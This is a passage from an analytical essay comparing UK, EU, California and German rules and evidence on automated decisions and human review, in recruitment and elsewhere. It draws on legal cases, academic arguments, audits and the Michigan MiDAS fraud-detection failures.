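An employer that qualifies must still provide the safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the Italian regulator's 2021 fine of €2.6 million against Foodinho, a food delivery company. The regulator found, among other things, that Foodinho made automated decisions about its riders on the basis of contractual necessity without suitable measures for riders to obtain human intervention and challenge the decisions.

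### Will the EU relax its rule?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would remove one of the strongest objections to automated shortlisting, that the employer could have paid people to read the applications. The employer would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for a contract, and the prohibition would otherwise remain. The proposal would therefore have brought EU law closer to UK law, but UK law would still have been much more permissive.

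The member states seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, reported that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have removed them. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions automated decisions among the main changes. This is weak evidence that the governments left Article 22 alone, since a summary can easily leave out a small amendment.

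The Commission's wording could still return in negotiations with the European Parliament, which can begin once Parliament has agreed its position. An employer would be unwise to build a recruitment system that depends on this. Enforcement is more likely to increase in the meantime, as the EU's data protection regulators have chosen AI in recruitment for coordinated action in 2027, according to CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*.

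### A right to an explanation

EU law gives a person subject to an automated decision a right to an explanation on request. The Court of Justice set out what this right involves in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she wasn't creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached that result.

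The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For a job applicant, this could mean learning that six more months of sales experience would have raised her score from 38 to 41.

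Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets, but the Court didn't accept this as an automatic reason to withhold information. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A vendor could therefore keep its formula from an applicant in some cases, but a confidentiality clause in its contract with the employer wouldn't be enough.

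The judgment doesn't bind UK courts, and the ICO's version is more generous in one respect, since the employer has to explain the decision without being asked. But the Court's idea of showing applicants what would have changed the result is still a useful model for a UK rejection email, because an applicant can check the explanation against her own CV.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most software that screens or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't require a person to review every application.

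Article 14 mainly requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. A separate provision requires the employer to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

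A trained overseer could do all of this without opening most of the files, by monitoring results, investigating odd patterns and stepping in when something looks wrong. The drafters did require people to check individual results in one area, remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They chose not to write a similar rule for recruitment.

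Employers risk assuming that complying with the AI Act also satisfies the EU GDPR. Ropes & Gray stresses that the two laws apply side by side. Having someone monitor the system as a whole may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR still prohibits rejecting an applicant before anyone has considered them, unless an exception applies.

National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that a recruitment system can be high-risk even where a person formally makes the final decision, so genuine human review doesn't exempt an employer from the AI Act. The employer would still have duties such as keeping logs, monitoring the system and, in some cases, informing workers' representatives.

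Employers have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the EU duties for high-risk employment systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them when it adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June. Article 22 of the EU GDPR applies in the meantime.

### California's version of the choice

The United States has no general federal rule on automated decisions, and New York City's law requires audits and notice. California comes closest to the UK's choice. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and employers that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover hiring and apply to businesses that fall under the state's privacy law because of their size or the amount of personal data they deal in.

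These rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who glances at the red scores fails this test almost as clearly as she fails the ICO's. These rules, like the UK's, do not cover an employer with genuine human review.

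An employer that automates must notify applicants before using the technology and, if they ask, explain how it reached the decision about them. In principle, applicants can also opt out. This right would be stronger than the UK's in one important way, because applicants could use it before the decision, while the job is still available.

In hiring, though, the exceptions make the right to opt out much weaker. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, which is roughly the British arrangement. It also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this second exception owes applicants notice and an explanation, but not an opt-out or an appeal. Even if the explanation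 reveals an obvious mistake, these rules don't require anyone to correct the decision.

California asks the employer to show that the tool works for applicants in general, while the UK lets each applicant argue that it failed in her case. A tool can easily meet California's standard and still make many individual mistakes. Ideally, employers would have to meet both requirements, and the ICO's expectations on bias testing bring the UK fairly close to that, at least in guidance.

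In September 2026 California also banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Job applicants may still be rejected without a human making the decision. Dismissal usually does more harm than a single rejection, and employers dismiss far fewer people than they reject, so they can afford to have a person consider each case. But someone rejected 100 times by similar tools may be no better off than someone who has been fired.

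### Does either route protect an employer from a discrimination claim?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. He was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

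Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She saw no good reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work, since doing so could undermine discrimination law.

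In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which lets other applicants aged 40 or over join the case. Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) said the case threatened to expose the practices of the more than 10,000 companies that use Workday's platform. These rulings concern who can be sued and who can join. They don't establish that the software discriminated, and the preliminary approval can be reversed once there is more evidence.

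Mobley's central claim is disparate impact. US law can forbid a selection practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify the practice. UK law on indirect discrimination is broadly similar. Neither depends on whether a person or a program made the decision. An employer can be liable if its tool unjustifiably screens out older people, even if it gives every applicant perfect information and a proper appeal. Having a recruiter read every file doesn't protect the employer either if the recruiter absorbs the tool's bias.

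The route may still affect how easily someone can prove a claim. Open automation applies one practice to everyone and leaves a record of it, so claimants can compare the success rates of different groups and argue that the same practice harmed them all. The judge in Mobley relied on a question common to all the claimants when she approved the collective action. Their case would have been harder to make if thousands of managers had used real discretion. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class action by around 1.5 million women largely because local managers had made the decisions in different ways.

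An employer's lawyer might therefore see some advantage in human review, but that would be a perverse reason to choose it, because scattered discrimination is no less harmful to the people affected. The same records also help an employer find a biased tool before it rejects many people. In California, separate civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. An employer that automates openly, tests the tool and acts on the results would have useful evidence to show a court.

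Nominal review offers the least protection. The tool's bias passes into the decisions more or less unchanged, and the employer can't credibly claim its managers exercised independent judgement if the logs show they confirmed 600 rejections in 20 minutes.

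## Should a person decide every case?

Few people defend nominal review in principle. The main disagreement is over whether every applicant deserves a person's judgement or a good decision, regardless of who or what makes it.

### What a reader might notice

A fit score reflects only what the tool's designers chose to measure. Suppose an applicant for a trainee manager's job left school at 16 and ran her father's market stall for four years while he was ill. A tool that scores exam results and previous employers will probably not count this experience. A recruiter who reads her letter can see that it matters, even if nobody told him to look for it.

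Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in the *Fordham Law Review* that automated decisions rely too heavily on data that is easy to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, an employer that wants people who are patient with customers may end up choosing people who do well in a timed game. They also think that humans often review an algorithm's output badly. Their argument therefore gives much more support to having recruiters read applications themselves than to having them check scores.

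*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) starts from the fact that any rule that works for most people will be wrong for some. It proposes judging such a rule by three factors: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. In hiring, these would presumably mean how much of the applicant's situation the score takes into account, how uncertain the score is for someone like her, and how much a mistake would hurt her. The tool does badly on the first two for the woman from the market stall, since few of the people in its data will have had a career like hers. But an employer could address part of this without a recruiter, by using a tool that takes in more of the application or flags uncertain scores.

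How much a reader can add also depends on the job. If a warehouse needs someone with a forklift licence who can work nights, a reader has little else to look for in the application. But if a graduate scheme selects for "potential", the criterion is so broad that almost anything in the application could be relevant.

### Should the decider be someone who could be judged?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) concede at the outset of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that the argument from unusual facts will "wear thin" as software improves, though they think it is plausible today that people catch errors that machines miss. They look for a reason to keep human judges even if machines become more accurate than people.

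Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of that kind, so that the judge and the judged could in principle change places. They call this role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, and this should affect how she judges. Software has nothing at stake, however accurate it is, because it can't be a defendant.

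The idea fits hiring less well than it first seems to. Nearly every recruiter has applied for jobs and most will do so again, but a recruiter who sifts applications for warehouse work will probably never apply for it, and a partner who has been at the same law firm for 30 years may barely remember applying for a job. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are also writing about democratic equality and take their example from the criminal courts. A private employer doesn't exercise power on behalf of the applicants it rejects, so it is less clear that the employer owes them a judge of their own kind.

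Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own decisions even if software does not. If role-reversibility in hiring is meant to stop employers from treating applicants carelessly, then giving reasons, testing and a working appeal could partly serve that purpose.

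In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect the idea to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. This seems to me the part of their argument that applies least well to recruitment. A court can show mercy to one defendant without convicting another, but a recruiter with 20 interview slots who takes pity on one candidate has to leave out someone else. There is still some value in a manager taking a chance on someone with a bad record, and an employer that wants this has to let managers depart from the score.

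Role-reversibility doesn't support nominal review, because the manager who glances at 600 red scores isn't judging anyone, even though she could easily be an applicant herself one day.

### Someone who can answer for the result

A recruiter who has considered an application can say why she rejected it. If her reasons are poor, her employer can retrain her or move her to other work. She may also feel some responsibility towards the applicant, which an automated scoring system can't. In practice, though, applicants rarely learn who rejected them, and the employer is legally responsible whether a person or a system decides. The benefit of having a recruiter decide depends on whether anyone asks for her reasons.

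This concern came up when the UK reform went through Parliament. In Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, a member of the House of Lords called the change a "material dilution" of people's rights. He worried that software with little oversight was already deciding who got a loan or a job. He also feared that ministers, who had the power to define meaningful involvement, could use that power to waive the restrictions wherever a human reviewer would hinder a tool's performance.

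He proposed two amendments. One would have given everyone a free, personalised explanation of any automated decision about them, in plain language, showing which of their data had probably influenced the result or what change would have produced a better one. The other would have required organisations to give human reviewers the training and authority to correct automated decisions. Although he criticised the reform, neither amendment would have made a person consider every case. The ICO now asks for much of what he wanted in its draft guidance.

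The minister replied that the ICO would update its guidance, and that the aim was to make sure "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". But the law lets employers use software to reject applicants, as long as they tell the applicants they have done so and review the decision on request.

### The case for letting software decide

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that no general justification for such a right works. He considers four: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and giving reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that automation harms society, for example by concentrating power. He also points out that people already shape a machine's decisions when they choose its data and its goal, so a right to a human decision is a claim about when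 a person gets involved.

Huq argues that a human check on a good tool can easily add more mistakes than it removes. His example is American sentencing, where federal judges followed binding guidelines, a very simple algorithm on paper, until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Similarly, when two hiring managers at the same company disagree about what a career gap means, an applicant's chances can depend on which of them opens her file.

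The best argument for human review is the story of Catherine Taylor, which Huq takes from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Taylor was refused housing assistance in Arkansas because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq answers that we should judge a system by all its mistakes, not by one rescue. The people who reach a human reviewer will often be those with money, education or persistence, and some will persuade the reviewer to grant a benefit they shouldn't have. He thinks it would be better to fix the system for everyone. That is reasonable advice for whoever designs the system, but following it would not have helped Taylor that year.

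In place of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The tool would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He uses "calibrated" loosely. In statistics, a score is calibrated if

P(suitable | score = s) = s

so that, of all the applicants with a score of 0.3, about 30% really are suitable. An employer that rejects everyone below 0.4 could check this only by interviewing some of them anyway, chosen at random, and counting how many turned out to be good.

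An employer that checks its tool can correct an error once for all applicants. If ten recruiters each undervalue experience in a family business, someone has to notice this in each recruiter's decisions and persuade all ten to change.

Public distrust can stop people from using even a good tool. Huq describes how, in 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and return to human decisions, which found far fewer. But workers who dig up a pipe soon learn whether the program was right, unlike an employer that rejects an applicant.

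Huq includes hiring among the decisions that machines could feasibly make, because hiring decisions are numerous and there is plenty of past data on them. But he would forbid a machine decision when there is no good measure of what it predicts, and he gives job performance as an example. A tool that predicts sales in the first six months might pass this test, but one that scores "cultural fit" almost certainly wouldn't. He also rules out decisions that call for moral judgement, and his analysis covers only decisions made by the state. His article supports acknowledged automation only for an employer that can show what its tool measures and how well.

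### When a reviewer makes a bad tool look safe

If reviewers correct few of a tool's mistakes, a rule that requires a reviewer may do harm as well as waste time. Green (2021) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions. He found that research mostly contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

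According to Green, these policies reassure officials and the public about tools they would otherwise question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they kept their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

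The policies also shift the blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen the system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service called it just a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

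Green writes about governments, but the same thing could easily happen in recruitment. A vendor can promise that its tool finds the best people while stating in the contract that a manager makes the final decision. If a rejected applicant sues, the vendor and the employer can blame the manager who glanced at the red scores, even though she chose neither the tool nor the deadline.

This is a strong argument against nominal review, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the manager. If a tool is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, and the reviewer can't correct it, the tool will be just as unreliable on its own. Green says governments should not respond by abandoning oversight and relying on autonomous algorithms. They should improve the tool or stop using it.

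His argument also concerns people who check an algorithm's output, so it counts less against genuine review than it may seem to. He cites research in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A recruiter who reads the application before seeing the score is doing more or less the same thing.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. A private employer has no electorate to approve its plan. The nearest equivalent in the UK is the data protection impact assessment, which employers write themselves and don't have to publish.

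### Before, after and above the decision

If a person at the point of decision is often a poor safeguard, people could take part at other stages. In the discussion paper *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl (2025) doubts that a single ban can work for fields as different as healthcare, consumer finance and employment. He would replace it with bans on particular automated decisions and other safeguards for the rest.

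Under his proposal, the people affected by an automated process would help shape it before an organisation uses it, and could challenge its decisions afterwards. Other people would oversee the process and regularly review its overall effects. Some decisions would still need a person every time, and he suggests terminating an employment contract as one of them. The EU's Platform Work Directive already requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account.

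UK employers that automate openly must already provide the "after" part, a review on request, and the ICO's expectations on bias testing cover some of the "above" part. The "before" part is mostly missing. Adams-Prassl and his colleagues have proposed information and consultation rights for workers, but applicants are hard to consult because they don't yet work for the employer and most never will. An employer could at least try a new tool on some recent applicants and ask them what they thought it measured.

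The proposal is still an outline, and reviewing a whole system can fail in the same way as reviewing single decisions, since a committee can approve a quarterly report without reading it. But reviewing the system requires far fewer attentive people. An employer can more easily find five people to study a tool's results properly than enough managers to read 9,900 rejected applications.

### What if every employer uses the same tool?

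Even a tool as accurate as a recruiter could leave some applicants much worse off, because many employers may use the same tool and it could reject the same people at each one. Critics sometimes call this shared reliance on one tool algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, a suitable person who applies to all ten gets two wrong rejections on average, and the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same score with the same cut-off, 20% of suitable applicants get ten rejections and the other 80% get none. The average number of mistakes is the same, so an employer that checks only its own accuracy would never notice the difference, though it matters greatly to an applicant who needs just one job.

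Human recruiters aren't independent either. They read similar advice, went to similar universities and often share prejudices. Suppose recruiters everywhere distrust long career gaps, and each rejects 80% of the suitable applicants who have one. Even without any software, the chance that such an applicant gets ten rejections in a row is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

This reply shows that shared human bias can shut people out, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In the example, a shared tool that wrongly rejected 20% of the applicants with career gaps would make a quarter as many mistakes as the recruiters, but it would shut out 20% of those applicants completely, while the recruiters would shut out 11%. Which is worse depends on how much weight we give to people who get no chance at all. I would give them quite a lot, though eight rejections out of ten are also a serious burden.

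Real employers are probably somewhere in between. Two companies that buy the same product may set different criteria, and no court has found that shared software caused Derek Mobley's 100 or so rejections. But the UK safeguards don't deal with the problem, because each employer reviews only its own decision. An applicant with ten rejections would have to complain ten times, and perhaps only the vendor could see the pattern. Genuine review at each employer would help only when recruiters departed from the score, and in the experiments they often didn't. Employers could also admit a few people from below the cut-off at random, which would give a wrongly scored applicant some chance somewhere and let each employer check its tool.

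### What applicants say

Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* describes focus groups that the ICO commissioned with 33 recent job applicants. Every participant reacted negatively to fully automated decisions, which they thought would dehumanise recruitment, discriminate and miss things such as personality. Almost all wanted a person to make the final decision.

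Most participants were comfortable with software that filtered applications on basic requirements, and many didn't consider this automation. They disagreed more about tools that score tests and recommend candidates. One graduate who had been asked to pump up virtual balloons wondered whether this measured a skill. Another participant preferred a scored test to a keyword search because it gave candidates a chance to show what they could do.

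Some participants initially thought software might be fairer than people. One described walking into an interview and seeing the interviewer's face drop because of his age or appearance, and said a machine would at least be consistent. Those who preferred human decisions mentioned common sense and the ability to read between the lines, but otherwise struggled to explain why people would decide better. One participant said having a person check an AI's results was a waste of time when that person "could have just looked in the first place".

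Several applicants for mid-level and senior jobs thought automation was more suitable for junior ones. One said it didn't really matter if software rejected a few better candidates, since ten people who could do the job would be left. This is true from the employer's point of view, but it is easier to accept for someone who isn't applying for the job.

We can't tell from these groups how common each view is. The sample was small and deliberately included more people from poorer and marginalised backgrounds, and the researchers weighted one of the four groups towards people who already disliked automation. Many participants had had a string of rejections. Participants wanted employers to tell them about automation before they applied, but many admitted they probably wouldn't look for the information. They also suggested regular spot checks by people, which under the ICO's draft guidance would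 leave most decisions solely automated.

According to the ICO, the survey in which 91% of UK adults expressed concern covered important decisions in any field. It doesn't show how many people would object to an automated first sift for a shop job, or whether they would still object if the alternative was a manager who barely looked at the applications.

Human review seems to make rejection easier to accept. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants viewed an organisation more favourably when a manager reviewed their rejection by AI. But applicants usually can't see how careful the manager's review was, so an employer could probably get much of the same goodwill from a nominal one.

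### What applicants choose

People may also behave differently when they are applying for a real job. In an experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

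With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly and were about equally likely to accept an offer. The AI agent sounded less natural, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of its interviews, but eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five of those with a choice picked it, possibly because it was more convenient.

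The applicants and the focus groups seem to disagree because they were answering different questions. In all three arms of the experiment, human recruiters decided whom to hire after assessing the interviews and a standardised test. Applicants chose only who would interview them. The experiment therefore didn't test automated rejection, and an employer can't cite it as evidence that applicants are happy for software to turn them down.

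If anything, it is evidence for giving human reviewers better material, though this takes more of their time. eWeek reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human interviews.

*Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments on a recruitment platform. Candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed a later human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other. The interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Both estimates are rather uncertain, and the larger one is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

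But when the platform made the AI interview compulsory, 75% of those invited didn't complete it. Completion seemed to depend more on how keenly people were looking for work than on how well they were likely to do, so the employer may not have lost its best candidates. It still shifted much of the screening work to applicants. Someone who sends 40 applications a month can't do 40 interviews, even if a person listens carefully to every recording.

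## What have other high-volume decisions shown?

Employers rarely find out whether they rejected the right people. Tax offices, benefits agencies, insurers and online platforms also decide millions of cases, but they leave better records because the people affected can usually demand that a decision be reopened. German tax offices automate openly. Michigan automated fraud accusations with hardly any working safeguards, and doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly signed denials in batches. EU law requires platforms to disclose automated removals and to involve people in handling users' complaints.

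### German income tax

Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessments since the Taxation Modernization Act took effect in January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter on the reform. The Fiscal Code, the country's general law on tax procedure, lets a tax office assess a return using only software unless there is reason for an official to handle the case.

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the German state's audit office, describes the risk filter that determines which income tax returns need an official's attention. If the filter flags nothing, the tax office can issue the assessment without any official seeing what was in the return. If it flags something, such as a kind of income the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's, the system produces a note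 for an official, who is generally supposed to deal with that note and leave the rest of the return alone.

A return can reach an official in two other ways. The Code requires tax offices to pick some returns at random, usually 2%, and examine them in full regardless of the filter's result. Section 150(7) also requires the tax form to include a free-text field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should look at, and an entry there takes the return out of full automation.

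The free-text field gives a taxpayer access to a person before the decision, which the UK safeguards don't. It would be hard to copy in recruitment. A taxpayer has reasons to leave the field blank, since an entry may delay her refund and invites someone to look at her return. But applicants competing for 100 places would have a strong reason to fill it in, so the employer would again have to read 10,000 applications.

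Software alone handles a fairly small but growing share of German income tax assessments. The share was 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question. Taxpayers filed 81% of income tax returns electronically in 2024, and most of those still went to an official, so paper forms can't be the main obstacle to automation.

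Tax offices in Baden-Württemberg handled 4,686,828 income tax cases in 2024 and automated 15.93% of them, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). No official looked at those roughly 747,000 cases. The average processing time fell from 63 days to 50 in the same year, but the automated share rose by only three percentage points. Even if the additional automated returns had taken no time, they would explain only about two of the 13 days.

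The state's share reached 18% in 2025. Members of the state parliament had understood the finance minister to say that AI was processing these returns, and asked about it. The ministry replied in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that the tax offices use no AI for this work.

### How open is the German system?

Parliament made the automation public by putting it in a statute, but an individual taxpayer may never notice it. When asked how people learn that software alone assessed their return, the Baden-Württemberg ministry pointed to a general data protection notice on the tax offices' websites. The ICO would not accept such a notice from a British employer, which has to explain the actual decision to each applicant. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes that the technical details of the risk filters are secret, presumably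 because taxpayers could use them to write returns that avoid a check.

The taxpayer also has weaker rights before an automated decision than before one made by an official. A tax office should normally let her comment before it departs from her return in a way that disadvantages her. Under the Fiscal Code (juris's English translation), the office may skip this step when it issues assessments by automated means, and it may leave out the reasons if the individual case doesn't merit them. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), adds that the office should also skip the hearing when it replaces her figures with data that a body such as an employer had to report electronically. If her employer reported the wrong salary, she could get a wrong tax bill without anyone asking her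 about it.

The taxpayer has a strong right to challenge an automated assessment afterwards. Legal 500, a guide for lawyers, confirms that she can appeal against it just as she can against one from an official. She has a month to object, free of charge, and the tax office must then look at the case again. The office can also correct obvious errors, such as arithmetical ones, at any time. For businesses, it usually keeps the whole assessment open for a later audit.

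German taxpayers use this right often, filing several million objections a year across all taxes. According to the federal finance ministry's statistics, roughly two-thirds of closed objections have for years ended in the taxpayer's favour. Many of these succeeded because the taxpayer sent a receipt they should have sent earlier, so the figure is a poor measure of how often the first assessment was careless. The statistics also combine automated assessments with those made by officials.

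### The random checks that weren't

Auditors have criticized the officials more than the principle of automation. The Rhineland-Palatinate audit office examined 488 of the assessments randomly selected for officials to check in full, and found fault with 293, or 60%. That figure includes cases in which an official had failed to look into a claim that may have been correct, so it isn't an error rate. The net loss to the state was about €175,000, or roughly €360 for each assessment examined.

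Officials had made further enquiries in only one case in five. They accepted doubtful figures that they could have checked in a minute, such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and her workplace. The auditors saw no difference in how thoroughly officials had checked these returns and the ordinary ones, where they only had to deal with the filter's notes.

The state tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in the purpose of random checks, and that they had since begun to correct more returns. But auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. The Bavarian audit office wanted firm action on the quality of the random checks. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) records that the finance ministry decided against special quality teams and relied on training and meetings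 to make tax offices more aware of the problem. The auditors accepted that this largely met their concerns. In its answer, the ministry listed what it had done but gave no measurement of whether the checks had improved.

The 2% of poor checks are nominal review, and they do unusual damage because tax administrations use the random cases to find out what the filter misses. Most of the evaluations that Rhineland-Palatinate supplied to the national working groups rested on these cases. If an official approves a random return without checking it properly, the system records that the filter was right to find nothing. This weakens the evidence about all the returns that no official sees. An employer that automates openly and relies on spot checks to test its tool could easily make the same mistake.

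Evidence on whether officials or the software make more errors is thin. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found clearly more errors in rental income where officials worked without the risk system, which could handle at most seven properties per taxpayer. But returns with more properties are more complicated, so officials may have made more errors because their cases were harder. In *Verluste bei Einkünften aus Kapitalvermögen* (2025), the same auditors objected to 31% of 583 cases involving investment losses. The tax offices had accepted 138 items without enough checking, and 78 items were plainly wrong.

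Tax officials did not always check returns carefully before the reform either. The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, had found that tax offices still couldn't guarantee lawful assessments for employees, and described the workload as at least as strained as in 2006. In 2024, tax offices still had almost 6,900 unfilled posts, according to the federal government.

The German case is the best evidence here that a large institution can automate openly for years without a scandal. It is less encouraging for an employer than it looks, because the software mostly makes decisions in people's favour. When a return's figures look ordinary, the software processes it without an official and largely accepts what the taxpayer declared. Returns that look odd go to a person. The ICO's hiring manager did the reverse, concentrating on the applicants the software had scored well and relying on the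 scores for the rest.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency automated decisions against claimants. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers had reported and flagged many of the differences as possible fraud. Some of these differences were harmless. For example, the system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, making it seem that she had worked in weeks when she was unemployed.

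The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used because her benefits had ended long before. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud by default. She then had to repay the benefits, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a claimant accused of fraud over $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

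The agency later reviewed its cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings that involved some human interaction. In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

The two error rates don't establish that human involvement halved the errors, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Claimants who never answered the questionnaire were likely to end up in the automated group, and a missing answer is poor evidence of fraud. Those who did answer gave the agency evidence to assess, and some of them presumably admitted a mistake or gave an unconvincing explanation.

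Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 90% of the fraud findings were wrong when the claimant hadn't answered, and 40% when she had, whoever made the decision. If nine in ten of the automated cases were unanswered, their overall error rate would be

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

If only 8% of the cases with human involvement were unanswered, theirs would be

0.08 × 90% + 0.92 × 40% ≈ 44%

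These are the rates the agency found, and the staff in this example corrected nothing. The real staff may have done much better. But if they received the easier cases, they may also have done worse than software would have on the same cases.

"Some human interaction" is also vague. It could mean that an employee phoned the claimant and weighed her account, or only that an employee pressed a button to move the case along. In its review, the agency didn't sort the cases by how much attention anyone had paid to them.

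The 44% is in some ways the more worrying figure for an employer that relies on a person in the process. Staff involvement wasn't enough to make the system safe, since nearly half of the fraud accusations that staff were involved in were wrong. That is a terrible result, even if it is better than 85%.

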